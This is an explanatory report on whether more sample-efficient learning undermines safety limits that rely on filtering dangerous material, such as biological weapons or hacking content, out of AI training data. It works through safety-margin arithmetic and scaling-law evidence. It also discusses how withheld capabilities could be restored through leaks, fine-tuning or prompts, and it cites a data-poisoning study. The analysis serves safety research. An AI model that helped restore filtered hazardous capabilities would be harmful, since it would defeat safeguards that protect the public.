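# Whether more sample-efficient AI learning weakens safety limits based on withheld training data

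## Withholding training data as a way to limit what an AI system can do

Developers can limit an AI system by leaving data about a dangerous field, such as biological weapons design, out of its training, so that the system never learns how that field works. This report examines the claim that this limit weakens as learning procedures need fewer examples. If so, a system could rebuild the missing knowledge from a little material that slipped through, a few hints, or a short exposure later on.

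Rathi and Radford (2026), who favour filtering training data, report strong results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* from removing medical text from the training of small language models. But they warn that much larger models might pick up a dangerous capability from the few samples that a filter misses.

A data restriction is any measure that keeps data from a chosen domain from shaping a model, and is meant to keep the model incapable in that domain. The withheld domain is the knowledge or skill that the measure is meant to exclude. A leak is material from that domain that reaches the model anyway.

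### Learner, domain model and planner

The case for withholding training data rests on a simple picture of a capable system with two parts, a learner and a planner. The learner is a general procedure that takes in data about a domain and produces a domain model, an internal account of how the domain works that is good enough to predict outcomes and plan with. The planner, or search procedure, uses the domain model to predict the results of possible actions and picks the action that best serves the goal. In symbols, M = L(D) and a = P(M, g), where L is the learner, D the data, M the domain model, P the planner, g the goal and a the action. If L and P are the same for every domain, what the system can plan about depends on D.

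A program can play many board games with a single search algorithm. From the current position, it lists the legal moves, works out the position after each one, repeats this several moves deep and chooses the move that leads to the best positions. The algorithm is not specific to any game, so the program can play chess or draughts once it is given the rules. Without the rules of Go, it cannot list any legal Go moves, and a faster processor does not help because there is nothing to search.

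Now suppose the program works out the rules of each game from records of past play. An engineer who wants a program that cannot play Go removes the Go records from the archive but misses fifty. With the same filtering and the same search algorithm, the program still can't play Go if its learning procedure needs 100,000 games to work out the rules, but it can if the procedure needs only forty.

Language models fit this description only loosely. A single network holds both the domain models and whatever does the planning, and developers train it on all domains together. No separate set of data corresponds to each skill, so someone has to decide which text belongs to the withheld domain. Text about a domain also differs somewhat from text that makes a model capable in it. Rathi and Radford concede that their filter removes text about the domain as a proxy for text that creates the capability,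 and that some influential passages may contain no recognisable domain knowledge. In the board-game case, records of other games played with Go stones might reveal some of Go's rules.

### How developers put data in and keep it out

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In in-context learning, the model picks up a task or facts from the text in its prompt, such as a document that a user pastes in or a search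 tool returns, and its weights don't change.

Pretraining filtering removes documents or tokens about a particular domain from the corpus before training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at the AI company Anthropic. A smaller model, called a classifier, scored every document for harmfulness. The researchers removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless chemistry and biology.

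Filtering takes less computation when a classifier reviews only some of the documents. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI summarizing a 2025 study of the same name, describes using a list of about 6,000 telltale terms to select roughly one document in ten for a classifier to review. The procedure covered more than 400 million documents and added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, so a harmless article with one hazardous paragraph can stay in the corpus without that paragraph. In one version, they replace the flagged tokens with a placeholder. In another, the tokens remain as context, but the model is not trained to predict them.

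A filter's miss rate is the share of withheld-domain material that it fails to remove. Even a low miss rate can leave a lot of text. If a domain made up one ten-thousandth of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a filter with a miss rate of 1 percent would let through 10 million tokens from that domain.

Unlearning alters an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, which spares the developer a new training run. Chen and colleagues explain that some methods run training in reverse on the unwanted text to raise the model's error on it, while others locate the knowledge inside the network and disrupt it. However, unlearned knowledge can return after a little further training, a problem called relearning. Rathi and Radford see this as a reason to act before pretraining, since a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it.

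### Fewer examples or less computation

Sample efficiency is easy to confuse with compute efficiency. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, and more compute-efficient if it needs less computation to reach that level. Either can improve without the other, as three hypothetical learners show.

| Learner | Examples needed | Passes over each example | Computation per pass | Total computation |
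|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1 | 1 unit | 10,000 units |
| B | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 units | 5,000 units |
| C | 1,000 | 20 | 1 unit | 20,000 units |

Suppose learner B needs half as much computation as learner A but no fewer examples, while learner C needs twice as much computation as A but only a tenth of the examples. If 1,000 examples from a withheld domain leak into training, that could be enough for C to learn the domain but far too few for A or B. The claim that more efficient learning weakens limits based on withheld data is therefore about learners like C, and faster or cheaper training is not by itself evidence for it.

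Many published efficiency figures measure computation rather than data. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* credits Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, with an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over the previous generation. This figure describes how efficiently computing power is turned into capability, not how many documents K3 needs to master a given subject. Similarly, Rathi and Radford's study reports a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown does not measure how many medical documents would undo the filtering.

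### A hard cap or a cost

People who propose a data restriction may be promising either a hard cap or a hurdle. A hard cap means that the system cannot do X, whoever uses it and whatever data they give it. A hurdle means that someone must supply a certain amount of data or effort before the system can do X. Leaving the rules of Go out of the chess program creates only a low hurdle, because anyone who can type in the rules can remove the limit in an afternoon.

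Developers of filtering methods mostly promise to make withheld capabilities harder to restore. EleutherAI uses the term "tamper-resistance" and avoids "tamper-robustness". It does not expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on an arbitrary amount of good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measures this resistance by testing filtered models against up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text related to biological threats. Such a measurement applies only to the kind of model and training method tested.

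More sample-efficient learning has different effects depending on whether withholding data is meant to prevent a model from gaining a capability or only to increase the data needed to teach it. Prevention fails the first time a leak, a prompt or a fine-tuning run supplies enough data, so anyone relying on it has to be confident that the model will always need more data than might reach it. When the aim is only to increase the data needed, the protection shrinks gradually. If a later model needed a tenth of the examples, a requirement of 300 million tokens would fall towards 30 million, and the developer could in principle measure the fall and add other safeguards. How much protection remains depends on who holds the data. One person would find it hard to assemble a large body of specialist text but not a handful of papers, so a gain in sample efficiency matters most when it reduces the requirement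 from the first to the second.

Withholding data may still be worthwhile even if it creates only a small obstacle. Rathi and Radford argue that an advanced model without built-in knowledge of a domain would have to reason about it at length in its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which would give monitoring software more to catch. This argument holds for models that a company hosts on its own machines, but it has little force for open-weight models, which anyone can download, fine-tune and run without monitoring.

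The cost of training a model on withheld material also matters to developers, who may want to restore that knowledge for some users. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wants one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. Rathi and Radford think a developer could instead train a filtered model on the missing material afterwards at reasonable cost, while an outsider would still find this expensive. That difference in cost depends on the developer having a large advantage in data or computing power, and a more sample-efficient learner would reduce the advantage in data.

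### Which developers filter today

Most frontier laboratories use some basic data filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card of August 2025, which covers two open-weight models, states that the company filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on what attackers could do with the same models, adds that the company roughly halved several biology-related datasets. This is a mild restriction, since a learner that needed half as many examples would roughly cancel it.

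OpenAI discloses less about its flagship. The training summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions "safety filtering before training" but names no hazardous domain. The account of training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives only one stated purpose for filtering, which is to reduce personal information. OpenAI rates the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the protections it presents are training against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), monitoring, and tighter security around the weights, rather than withheld training data. Chen and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment with models trained for the purpose, which does not establish what the company removes from the training data of the models it sells.

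Outsiders can seldom judge how strong these filters are. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no provider that reported filtering had described its method, the amount of data it removed or the effect on capabilities. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, attributed the lack of disclosure to competition and worry about copyright. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said.

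In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight successor to K3, after removing cyberattack-related material from the training data. The company said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent.

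Moonshot AI removed the material only late in the model's training, however. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the removals applied to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and to the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. K3 had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. The unrestricted version gained 57.2 points over K3 and the restricted one gained 47.7, so about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking ability did not require the withheld material. Moonshot had kept the model's general coding skills intact, and much of hacking relies on those skills.

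## The argument that better learners need only a small leak

No filter removes everything, so a data restriction works only if the material that gets through is too little to learn from. How much is too little depends on the learner. People who doubt that data restrictions will last reason as follows:

1. Some material from the withheld domain reaches the learner despite the restriction.
2. A learner gains a capability in the domain once it has received enough of this material.
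3. A more sample-efficient learner needs less of it.
4. Learning procedures are becoming more sample-efficient and will continue to do so.
5. Developers are not reducing leaks as fast as learners are reducing the amount of data they need.
6. Leaks that are too small to matter today will therefore become large enough to teach the capability.

The claims about leaks, progress in learning and the pace of improvement in filters are empirical. The claim that a better learner needs less data is true by definition for the kind of data on which the improvement was measured. Whether it also holds for a withheld domain has to be tested, because a procedure that learns mathematics from a tenth of the text may not do the same for virology. Treating a definite amount of material as "enough" is a simplification, since capability often grows gradually and some passages are more informative than others.

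### The safety margin

Let N be the number of tokens about the withheld domain in the unfiltered corpus, e the fraction of them that the filter misses, and n the number of such tokens that the learner needs to reach the capability. The leak is then eN tokens. The restriction holds while eN is less than n, or equivalently while its safety margin, n / (eN), is above 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains one billion tokens about the withheld domain, the filter misses 1 percent of them, and the learner needs one billion. Then 10 million tokens leak, and the learner needs 100 times that many, a margin of 100. Now suppose sample efficiency improves 17.5-fold, the gain that Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured for further training on mathematical text. The learner then needs about 57 million tokens, and the margin falls to about 5.7.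 After a thousandfold gain, the learner needs only one million tokens, a tenth of what leaks.

| Gain in sample efficiency | Tokens needed (n) | Margin with a 1% miss rate | Miss rate that would keep the margin at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 100 | 1% |
| 10-fold | 100 million | 10 | 0.1% |
| 17.5-fold | 57 million | 5.7 | 0.057% |
| 100-fold | 10 million | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000-fold | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.001% |

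Each tenfold gain in sample efficiency requires a tenfold lower miss rate to keep the same margin. In the last row, the filter could let through only 10,000 tokens out of a billion, about as much text as a long magazine article. If the data that learners need halved every year and the filter stayed the same, a margin of 100 would run out in less than seven years, and sooner if the literature on the domain kept growing.

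Lowering the miss rate means removing more harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous material, but that only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant removing more than 8 percent of the training data. A developer who wanted to catch 99.8 percent with the same classifier would have to flag even more.

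However, better learning makes the loss of harmless text easier to tolerate. Rathi and Radford set their classifier to remove much more text than the setting that best balanced its errors would have. As models grew, this filtering brought them closer to the goal of having little medical knowledge and much knowledge of everything else. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a large enough model is sufficiently sample-efficient to learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. The most aggressive filters still reduced performance on other subjects in these experiments, which used models of up to 521 million parameters, the usual measure of model size. But a gain in sample efficiency evidently lowers n and also lets a developer accept the stricter filtering needed for a lower e. Which effect is larger depends on how cleanly the dangerous text separates from the rest. If the same textbook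 chapter teaches both vaccine production and pathogen production, a developer cannot remove it without losing the harmless skill, however good the learner.

A better filter cannot remove material that someone supplies after training. If a user adds S tokens by fine-tuning or in a prompt, the margin becomes n / (eN + S), or n / S with a perfect filter. In the example, a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency reduces the requirement to a million tokens, or roughly ten books. For an open-weight model, n can also fall after release, because anyone who later invents a more sample-efficient way to fine-tune can apply it to the released weights.

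Developers can estimate N and e by inspecting samples of the corpus. Estimating n is harder because it requires training models on increasing amounts of the dangerous material, or of a harmless substitute such as ordinary medicine, to see when the capability appears. A developer who relies on the margin for several years also has to forecast n for future learners.

### Who has made the argument

GPT-2 gave an early sign in 2019 that small leaks can matter. OpenAI had trained the language model on English documents, a few of which contained short French phrases. Rathi and Radford recall that researchers could still get basic French out of the model with suitable prompts.

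Low sample efficiency was at first an argument for filtering training data. In the 2023 post *On excluding dangerous information from training*, ShayBenMoshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, proposed that developers leave out material on hacking techniques and on making pathogens. The post acknowledged that a filter would miss some of this material, but argued that because models' sample efficiency was "very low at the present", a filter with a "moderately low" rate of misses would probably still greatly reduce dangerous capabilities. This argument for tolerating an imperfect filter no longer holds if models become sample-efficient.

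ShayBenMoshe presented exclusion as a way to buy time. A model could get around it by looking up the information and learning it during use, or by inventing the techniques itself, but the post expected both to become possible only after models had become dangerous for other reasons. One reader worried that the proposal would distract from the prospect of an AI that could work out hacking from scratch, and ShayBenMoshe agreed that anyone writing on the subject should stress this limit.

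Defenders of withholding data usually argue that it does not have to work against every possible system. A superintelligent system might infer whatever the filter removed, but removing the text has little downside and may hold back the weaker systems that come first. This argument supports withholding data as an obstacle, but not as a firm limit on what a system can learn.

Shilov and colleagues made the argument most clearly in December 2025, writing that because sample efficiency improves as models get larger, even small amounts of mislabelled content could produce dangerous capabilities. For this reason, they proposed an alternative to filtering. The model trains on the dangerous text, but the training software directs what it learns from that text into a designated part of the network, which the developer later deletes. What the model learns from unlabelled dangerous passages tends to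 end up in the same part, so the method depends less on labelling nearly all of them.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models will require increasingly extensive filtering. The group includes the researchers who led *Deep Ignorance*. Some other researchers are more pessimistic and expect even aggressive filtering to work only for a while.

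### Will filtering stop improving with size?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, a pattern they call "U-shaped" scaling. Under this pattern, as model size increased, a filtered model's performance in the withheld domain would first fall relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, then rise again.

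The fall and the rise would have different causes. A larger unfiltered model learns more from the plentiful text about the domain, while a larger filtered model has little such text to learn from, so the gap between them widens. Once models can learn from the few samples that slipped through the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool returns, the filtered model begins to catch up. Filtering could therefore fail for large models even if the gap widens with size among small ones.

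Two later studies also found that the gap widened, with no upturn. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained with and without selected subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text.

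But a filtered model can improve even as the gap between it and the unfiltered model widens. In one test, Maiwald and colleagues had models rank mutations in viral proteins by their effect, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement with laboratory results. Between the smallest and the largest model size, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filter had become more effective by the usual measure, which is the gap, but the filtered model had also become better at the withheld task. For safety, the filtered model's own performance matters more than the gap, because the developer never releases the unfiltered model.

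The protein study is also a weak test of whether leaks cause an upturn, because few viral proteins can have leaked into the training data. The researchers used database labels that identify each protein's source to choose what to remove, and in their strictest version they also removed closely related non-viral proteins. Rathi and Radford used a classifier with an error rate of about 11 percent, but they tested much smaller models than companies now sell, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

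The amount of retraining a filtered model needs is more direct evidence about n, but the studies disagree on how it changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their pretraining, to match their unfiltered counterparts, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Both used the performance of an unfiltered model of the same size as the target, which rises as models grow. A fixed target, such as the ability to complete one particular dangerous task, could give a different trend, because a large model might reach it well before matching its unfiltered counterpart.

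### What a leaked token is worth

The margin formula includes the number of leaked tokens but not the amount of other text around them. The number was also what mattered in an experiment on poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to make a model misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of planted examples was enough to poison models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean data.

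Image generators behaved differently. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) added the same 96,000 unsafe images to corpora of about 8 million and 1 million images, then trained a model on each for the same number of steps. They tested the models mostly with prompts designed to provoke unsafe pictures. Of the pictures generated, 20.6 percent were unsafe for the model trained on the larger corpus and 26.2 percent for the model trained on the smaller one. When they kept the share of unsafe images at 1.2 percent, the two corpus sizes gave almost the same result. Longer training didn't explain the difference either, since doubling the number of steps at a fixed share of 0.6 percent raised the unsafe rate only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent.

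Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that text models can fail to learn facts repeated many times in training. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. It began to learn them when their share exceeded about 30 percent. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its prediction error most by using its capacity on the patterns of web text, until biographies are common enough to be worth storing.

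These results probably differ because the models were learning different things. A planted behaviour is simple and takes up little capacity, so a few hundred examples can teach it regardless of what else is in the corpus. The test on image generators measured how often a model produces something, and frequency in the output tends to follow frequency in the training data. A large body of unrelated facts competes with everything else the model learns for capacity. A dangerous capability might need a few key ideas or thousands of details, so either pattern could apply.

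If a leak's share of the training data does matter, a large corpus dilutes the leak, and the simple formula understates the protection. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a leak of 10 million tokens is one part in a million. But dilution is unreliable protection for two reasons. Gu and colleagues found that the critical share falls as models get larger, following a power law, so a larger model can learn from a diluted leak even if the learning procedure hasn't improved. Also, a person who fine-tunes a model on a withheld subject can make that subject 100 percent of the fine-tuning data.

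How often a leaked document is repeated also matters. Gu and colleagues got small models to remember more biographies by deleting some at random, because each remaining biography then appeared more often. A filter could accidentally have a similar effect if it removes nearly all the documents in a domain but misses one that hundreds of websites have copied. The model may then learn that document well.

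Leaked tokens may also be more or less useful than the average token from the domain. A filter tends to miss passages with little specialist vocabulary, and many of these will be passing mentions in news stories and novels that teach nothing. If leaked tokens were on average a tenth as useful as typical ones, the true margin in the example would be 1,000 instead of 100. But Rathi and Radford think a classifier may overlook influential passages, which would lower the margin. It also doesn't help much if the useful passages are scattered among rubbish. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of filters that select for quality, found that sufficiently large models extract useful information even from very noisy data.

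### Facts that no learner can infer

Sample efficiency cannot rise without limit, because a learner cannot get more information out of its data than the data contains. Suppose a fact F is equally likely to be any of 2^k possibilities, and nothing in the training data D depends on which one is true. The model M comes from D alone, so it does not depend on F either, and its best guess is right with probability 1/2^k. For k = 30, that is about one in a billion. More generally, every learning procedure, including any invented in the future, satisfies I(M; F) ≤ I(D; F), where I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable gives about another.

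Suppose a machine has 1,000 settings, each chosen at random from 16 values. Each setting carries 4 bits, so the full configuration carries 4,000. If a leak reveals 250 settings, 3,000 bits are still missing. Even the best possible learner could only guess the other 750 settings, and would get about 47 right by chance. A better learning procedure might pick up the 250 leaked settings from one reading instead of a hundred, but it could not infer the others. The invented biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiment contain facts of this kind, since the researchers chose each person's birth date, city and employer at random.

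This floor protects only information that does not leak. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive at most about 17 bits from each token, so 241 tokens could in principle carry the entire 4,000-bit configuration. Ordinary prose is much less dense, but a page or two of plain settings would be enough for a learner that remembers text after one reading. Models today often need many repetitions, so sample efficiency could improve a great deal before reaching this minimum.

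Any real domain also contains facts that are not arbitrary. The password to a laboratory's computer is arbitrary, but the boiling point of a solvent follows from physics and chemistry that no developer would remove from the training data. When permitted text constrains a withheld fact, a good enough reasoner may be able to work it out. Friedrich and colleagues found that 16.6 percent of their model's pictures were unsafe even after they had removed every image that their main classifier flagged.

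A system that can experiment can also collect the missing bits itself. Testing each of the 750 unknown settings separately would take at most 16 tries per setting, or 12,000 in all. But if the system can test only complete configurations and learns nothing from a near miss, it faces 2^3000 combinations, too many to ever search. The protection from withholding data therefore depends partly on how much feedback the system gets from a nearly correct attempt.

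### Different thresholds within one domain

A gain in sample efficiency measured in one field may not apply in another. Kim and colleagues estimated a gain of only 5.17-fold when they trained models from scratch on general web text, using techniques similar to those behind the 17.5-fold gain on mathematical text. In the worked example, the smaller gain would leave a margin of about 19 instead of 5.7. The experiments differ in more than subject matter, but gains could plausibly be largest in subjects a model already partly knows. A model that knows algebra needs to learn only the new part of a text on number theory, while a model that knows no biology has to learn what a cell is before it can use a paper on viral proteins.

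If that is right, the breadth of a filter matters as well as its miss rate. Removing a whole science, unlike removing a narrow topic, also removes the background that makes a leaked fragment easy to understand, and so raises n. The evidence so far fits this. Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that filtering entire areas of science or engineering gives more durable protection than filtering niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. However, broad filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate users need, and a model without biology is of no use to biologists.

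The same filter can have very different effects within one withheld domain, so a single n for "virology" would hide these differences. In the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues tested, removing viral proteins reduced the score for ranking mutations by 0.342 for the family of viruses that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Filtering also hurt predictions of how well a mutated virus functions more than it hurt predictions of whether a protein stays stable. The researchers take this as a sign that some kinds of prediction carry over from non-viral proteins more readily than others.

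Facts, skills and practical know-how probably differ in the same way. One clear sentence can supply a fact, so a very efficient learner needs close to one exposure, provided the leak contains that sentence. A model can practise general skills, such as debugging or experimental design, on harmless examples. ShayBenMoshe argued that writing secure software and attacking it require quite different knowledge, so a developer could remove one and keep the other. If the two overlap more than that, the model already has much of the withheld skill, and a small leak adds less.

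Practical know-how that nobody has written down, such as how a cell culture should look on the third day, is not in the corpus. N is close to zero for that part of the domain, and the model would lack this knowledge even without the filter. Greater sample efficiency on text does not change that. But sample efficiency could matter a great deal once a laboratory starts to record its daily work on video or lets a model watch, because a model that needs three demonstrations instead of three thousand could learn the technique in a week.

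A dangerous task usually requires several of these ingredients together, and the scarcest one sets the threshold. Suppose a procedure has 20 essential steps and a leak teaches each step with an independent probability of 90 percent. The model then has about a 12 percent chance of learning all 20. At 99 percent per step, the chance is about 82 percent. A model can therefore know most of a domain and fail at the task, then succeed after a small improvement in learning. A developer who tests only the complete task would get little warning, while tests of the separate steps would show the model getting closer.

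## Whether AI systems are coming to need fewer examples

The argument against data restrictions depends on AI systems needing less data over time. Newer models know more than older ones, but that doesn't show that they learn from fewer examples. A new model can outperform its predecessor because it is larger, was trained with a better procedure, or was trained on better text. A larger size or a better procedure lets a model learn more from the same documents, so either could make a leak of withheld data more dangerous. Better text doesn't change how much a model can learn from a given document. Published figures often don't separate the effects of these causes.

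### Larger models learn more from the same text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text. They scored each model by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. Larger models needed fewer training tokens to reach any given loss. A very large model needed almost 100 times fewer than the smallest model that could reach the same loss.

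That figure comes from an extreme starting point. A model that can only just reach a given loss needs a huge amount of text to do so, so almost any larger model needs little by comparison. Enlarging a model that is already a sensible size reduces the text needed by much less.

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula that makes it possible to work out how much less. It is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after the model they trained to test it:

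L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (In the earlier formula for the safety margin, N meant the number of tokens about the withheld domain.) E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text is never completely predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The researchers fitted the exponents to their training runs and got about 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b.

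Suppose a developer has chosen N and D to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly 6ND operations. The most that a larger model could save follows in four steps:

1. With computation fixed, a model with 1 percent more parameters can train on about 1 percent fewer tokens. At the best choice of N and D, this exchange neither helps nor hurts, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
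2. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
3. If N grows without limit, the size term vanishes. The model can then reach the old loss with a smaller dataset D′, for which B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. The saving is D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the 2022 exponents, the saving is about 8.5-fold, and most of it comes early. A 2024 re-analysis of the same training runs put the exponents at about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives a saving of about 7-fold.

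| Increase in model size | Reduction in data needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 100-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 7.3-fold |
| Unlimited | 8.5-fold |

If the data needed to learn a withheld domain fell in the same proportion, a safety margin of 100 would drop to about 27 with a model ten times larger, and to about 12 with one of unlimited size. That reduction would be tolerable for a developer who started with a margin of 100, but not for one who started with a margin of 5.

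However, many commercial models don't start from the best balance of size and data. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the formula recommends. Kim and colleagues put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, against about 20 for a compute-optimal model. Most of the avoidable error in these heavily trained models comes from their small size, and the formula implies that a model of unlimited size could match them with roughly 200 times less data. This is also why Kaplan and colleagues could find a reduction of almost a hundredfold. The limit of 8.5 therefore applies only to models that start from the best balance, and a company that moves from small, heavily trained models to large ones could see a much bigger gain.

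The formula also assumes that size and data contribute separately, so a shortage of text worsens a large model's predictions exactly as much as a small one's. Kaplan and colleagues had combined the two differently, and noted that other combinations were possible. Their equation implies that an infinitely large model could match a billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens while using only about 4 billion, roughly a fifth as many. The two formulas therefore give similar estimates of the effect near the usual balance of parameters and tokens.

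Both are fits to average loss over ordinary text, which depends mostly on common words and phrases, so rare facts may follow a different pattern. The exponents are also specific to the training procedure that produced them.

### Using more computation to save data

Companies have a commercial reason to look for better training procedures. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computation developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold a year. After five years at those rates, a developer would have about 1,000 times as much computation and only 16 percent more text.

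To see what a developer in that position could do, Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. Developers who are short of text usually repeat it and use a larger model. Both helped at first and then made things worse, because the models began to overfit, memorising the training text and predicting new text less well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla formula cannot account for this result, because under it a larger model never does worse.

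The first remedy was regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training data. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength. With that change, and the number of passes through the data adjusted to match, larger models again did better than smaller ones.

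The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, changing the random starting weights and the order of the text each time. A single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the text, and separately trained models tend to learn different ones, so averaging their predictions uses more of what the text contains. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for one regularized model of any size.

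| Training recipe | Best estimated loss on new text | Estimated saving in data | Largest saving without extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | None | None |
| Strong regularization | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Regularization and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The 5.17-fold figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it cut the data needed 3.75-fold. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found about the same proportional savings. A commercial pretraining run uses thousands of times more text, so the claim that the savings persist at full scale is an extrapolation.

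An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation through distillation, which trains one model on the output of another. They trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Even distilling a single model into a new one of the same size produced a model that performed better than the original. In both cases, the gains came from using more computation to get more out of the existing text, without adding new information about the world.

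The 17.5-fold saving on mathematical text came from a different experiment. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model that had already finished pretraining, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical dataset of 73 billion. With the usual settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3 to 30.6 percent. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data raised it to 35.8 percent. An ensemble of eight such models reached 40.6 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for a model trained with the usual settings on all 73 billion tokens.

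This comparison probably overstates the new procedure's benefit. Only the runs on 4 billion tokens used the improved settings, and smaller batches alone had added almost 4 points, so the run on 73 billion tokens might have improved with those settings too. No single model trained on the small dataset matched the run on the large one, and only an ensemble of four beat it. Still, this test is the closest to what someone restoring a withheld subject would face, because it starts with a capable model and a small specialist dataset. Weight decay made no useful difference here, which suggests that gains from one stage of training do not necessarily carry over to another.

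Weight decay, ensembles and distillation are all old techniques, but developers had little reason to push them this far while fresh text was plentiful. The results therefore show unused room for improvement, but do not establish that sample efficiency has been rising from year to year. For the durability of a data restriction, this unused room is more worrying than a yearly rise would be, because a developer or an outsider with spare computing power could exploit it immediately.

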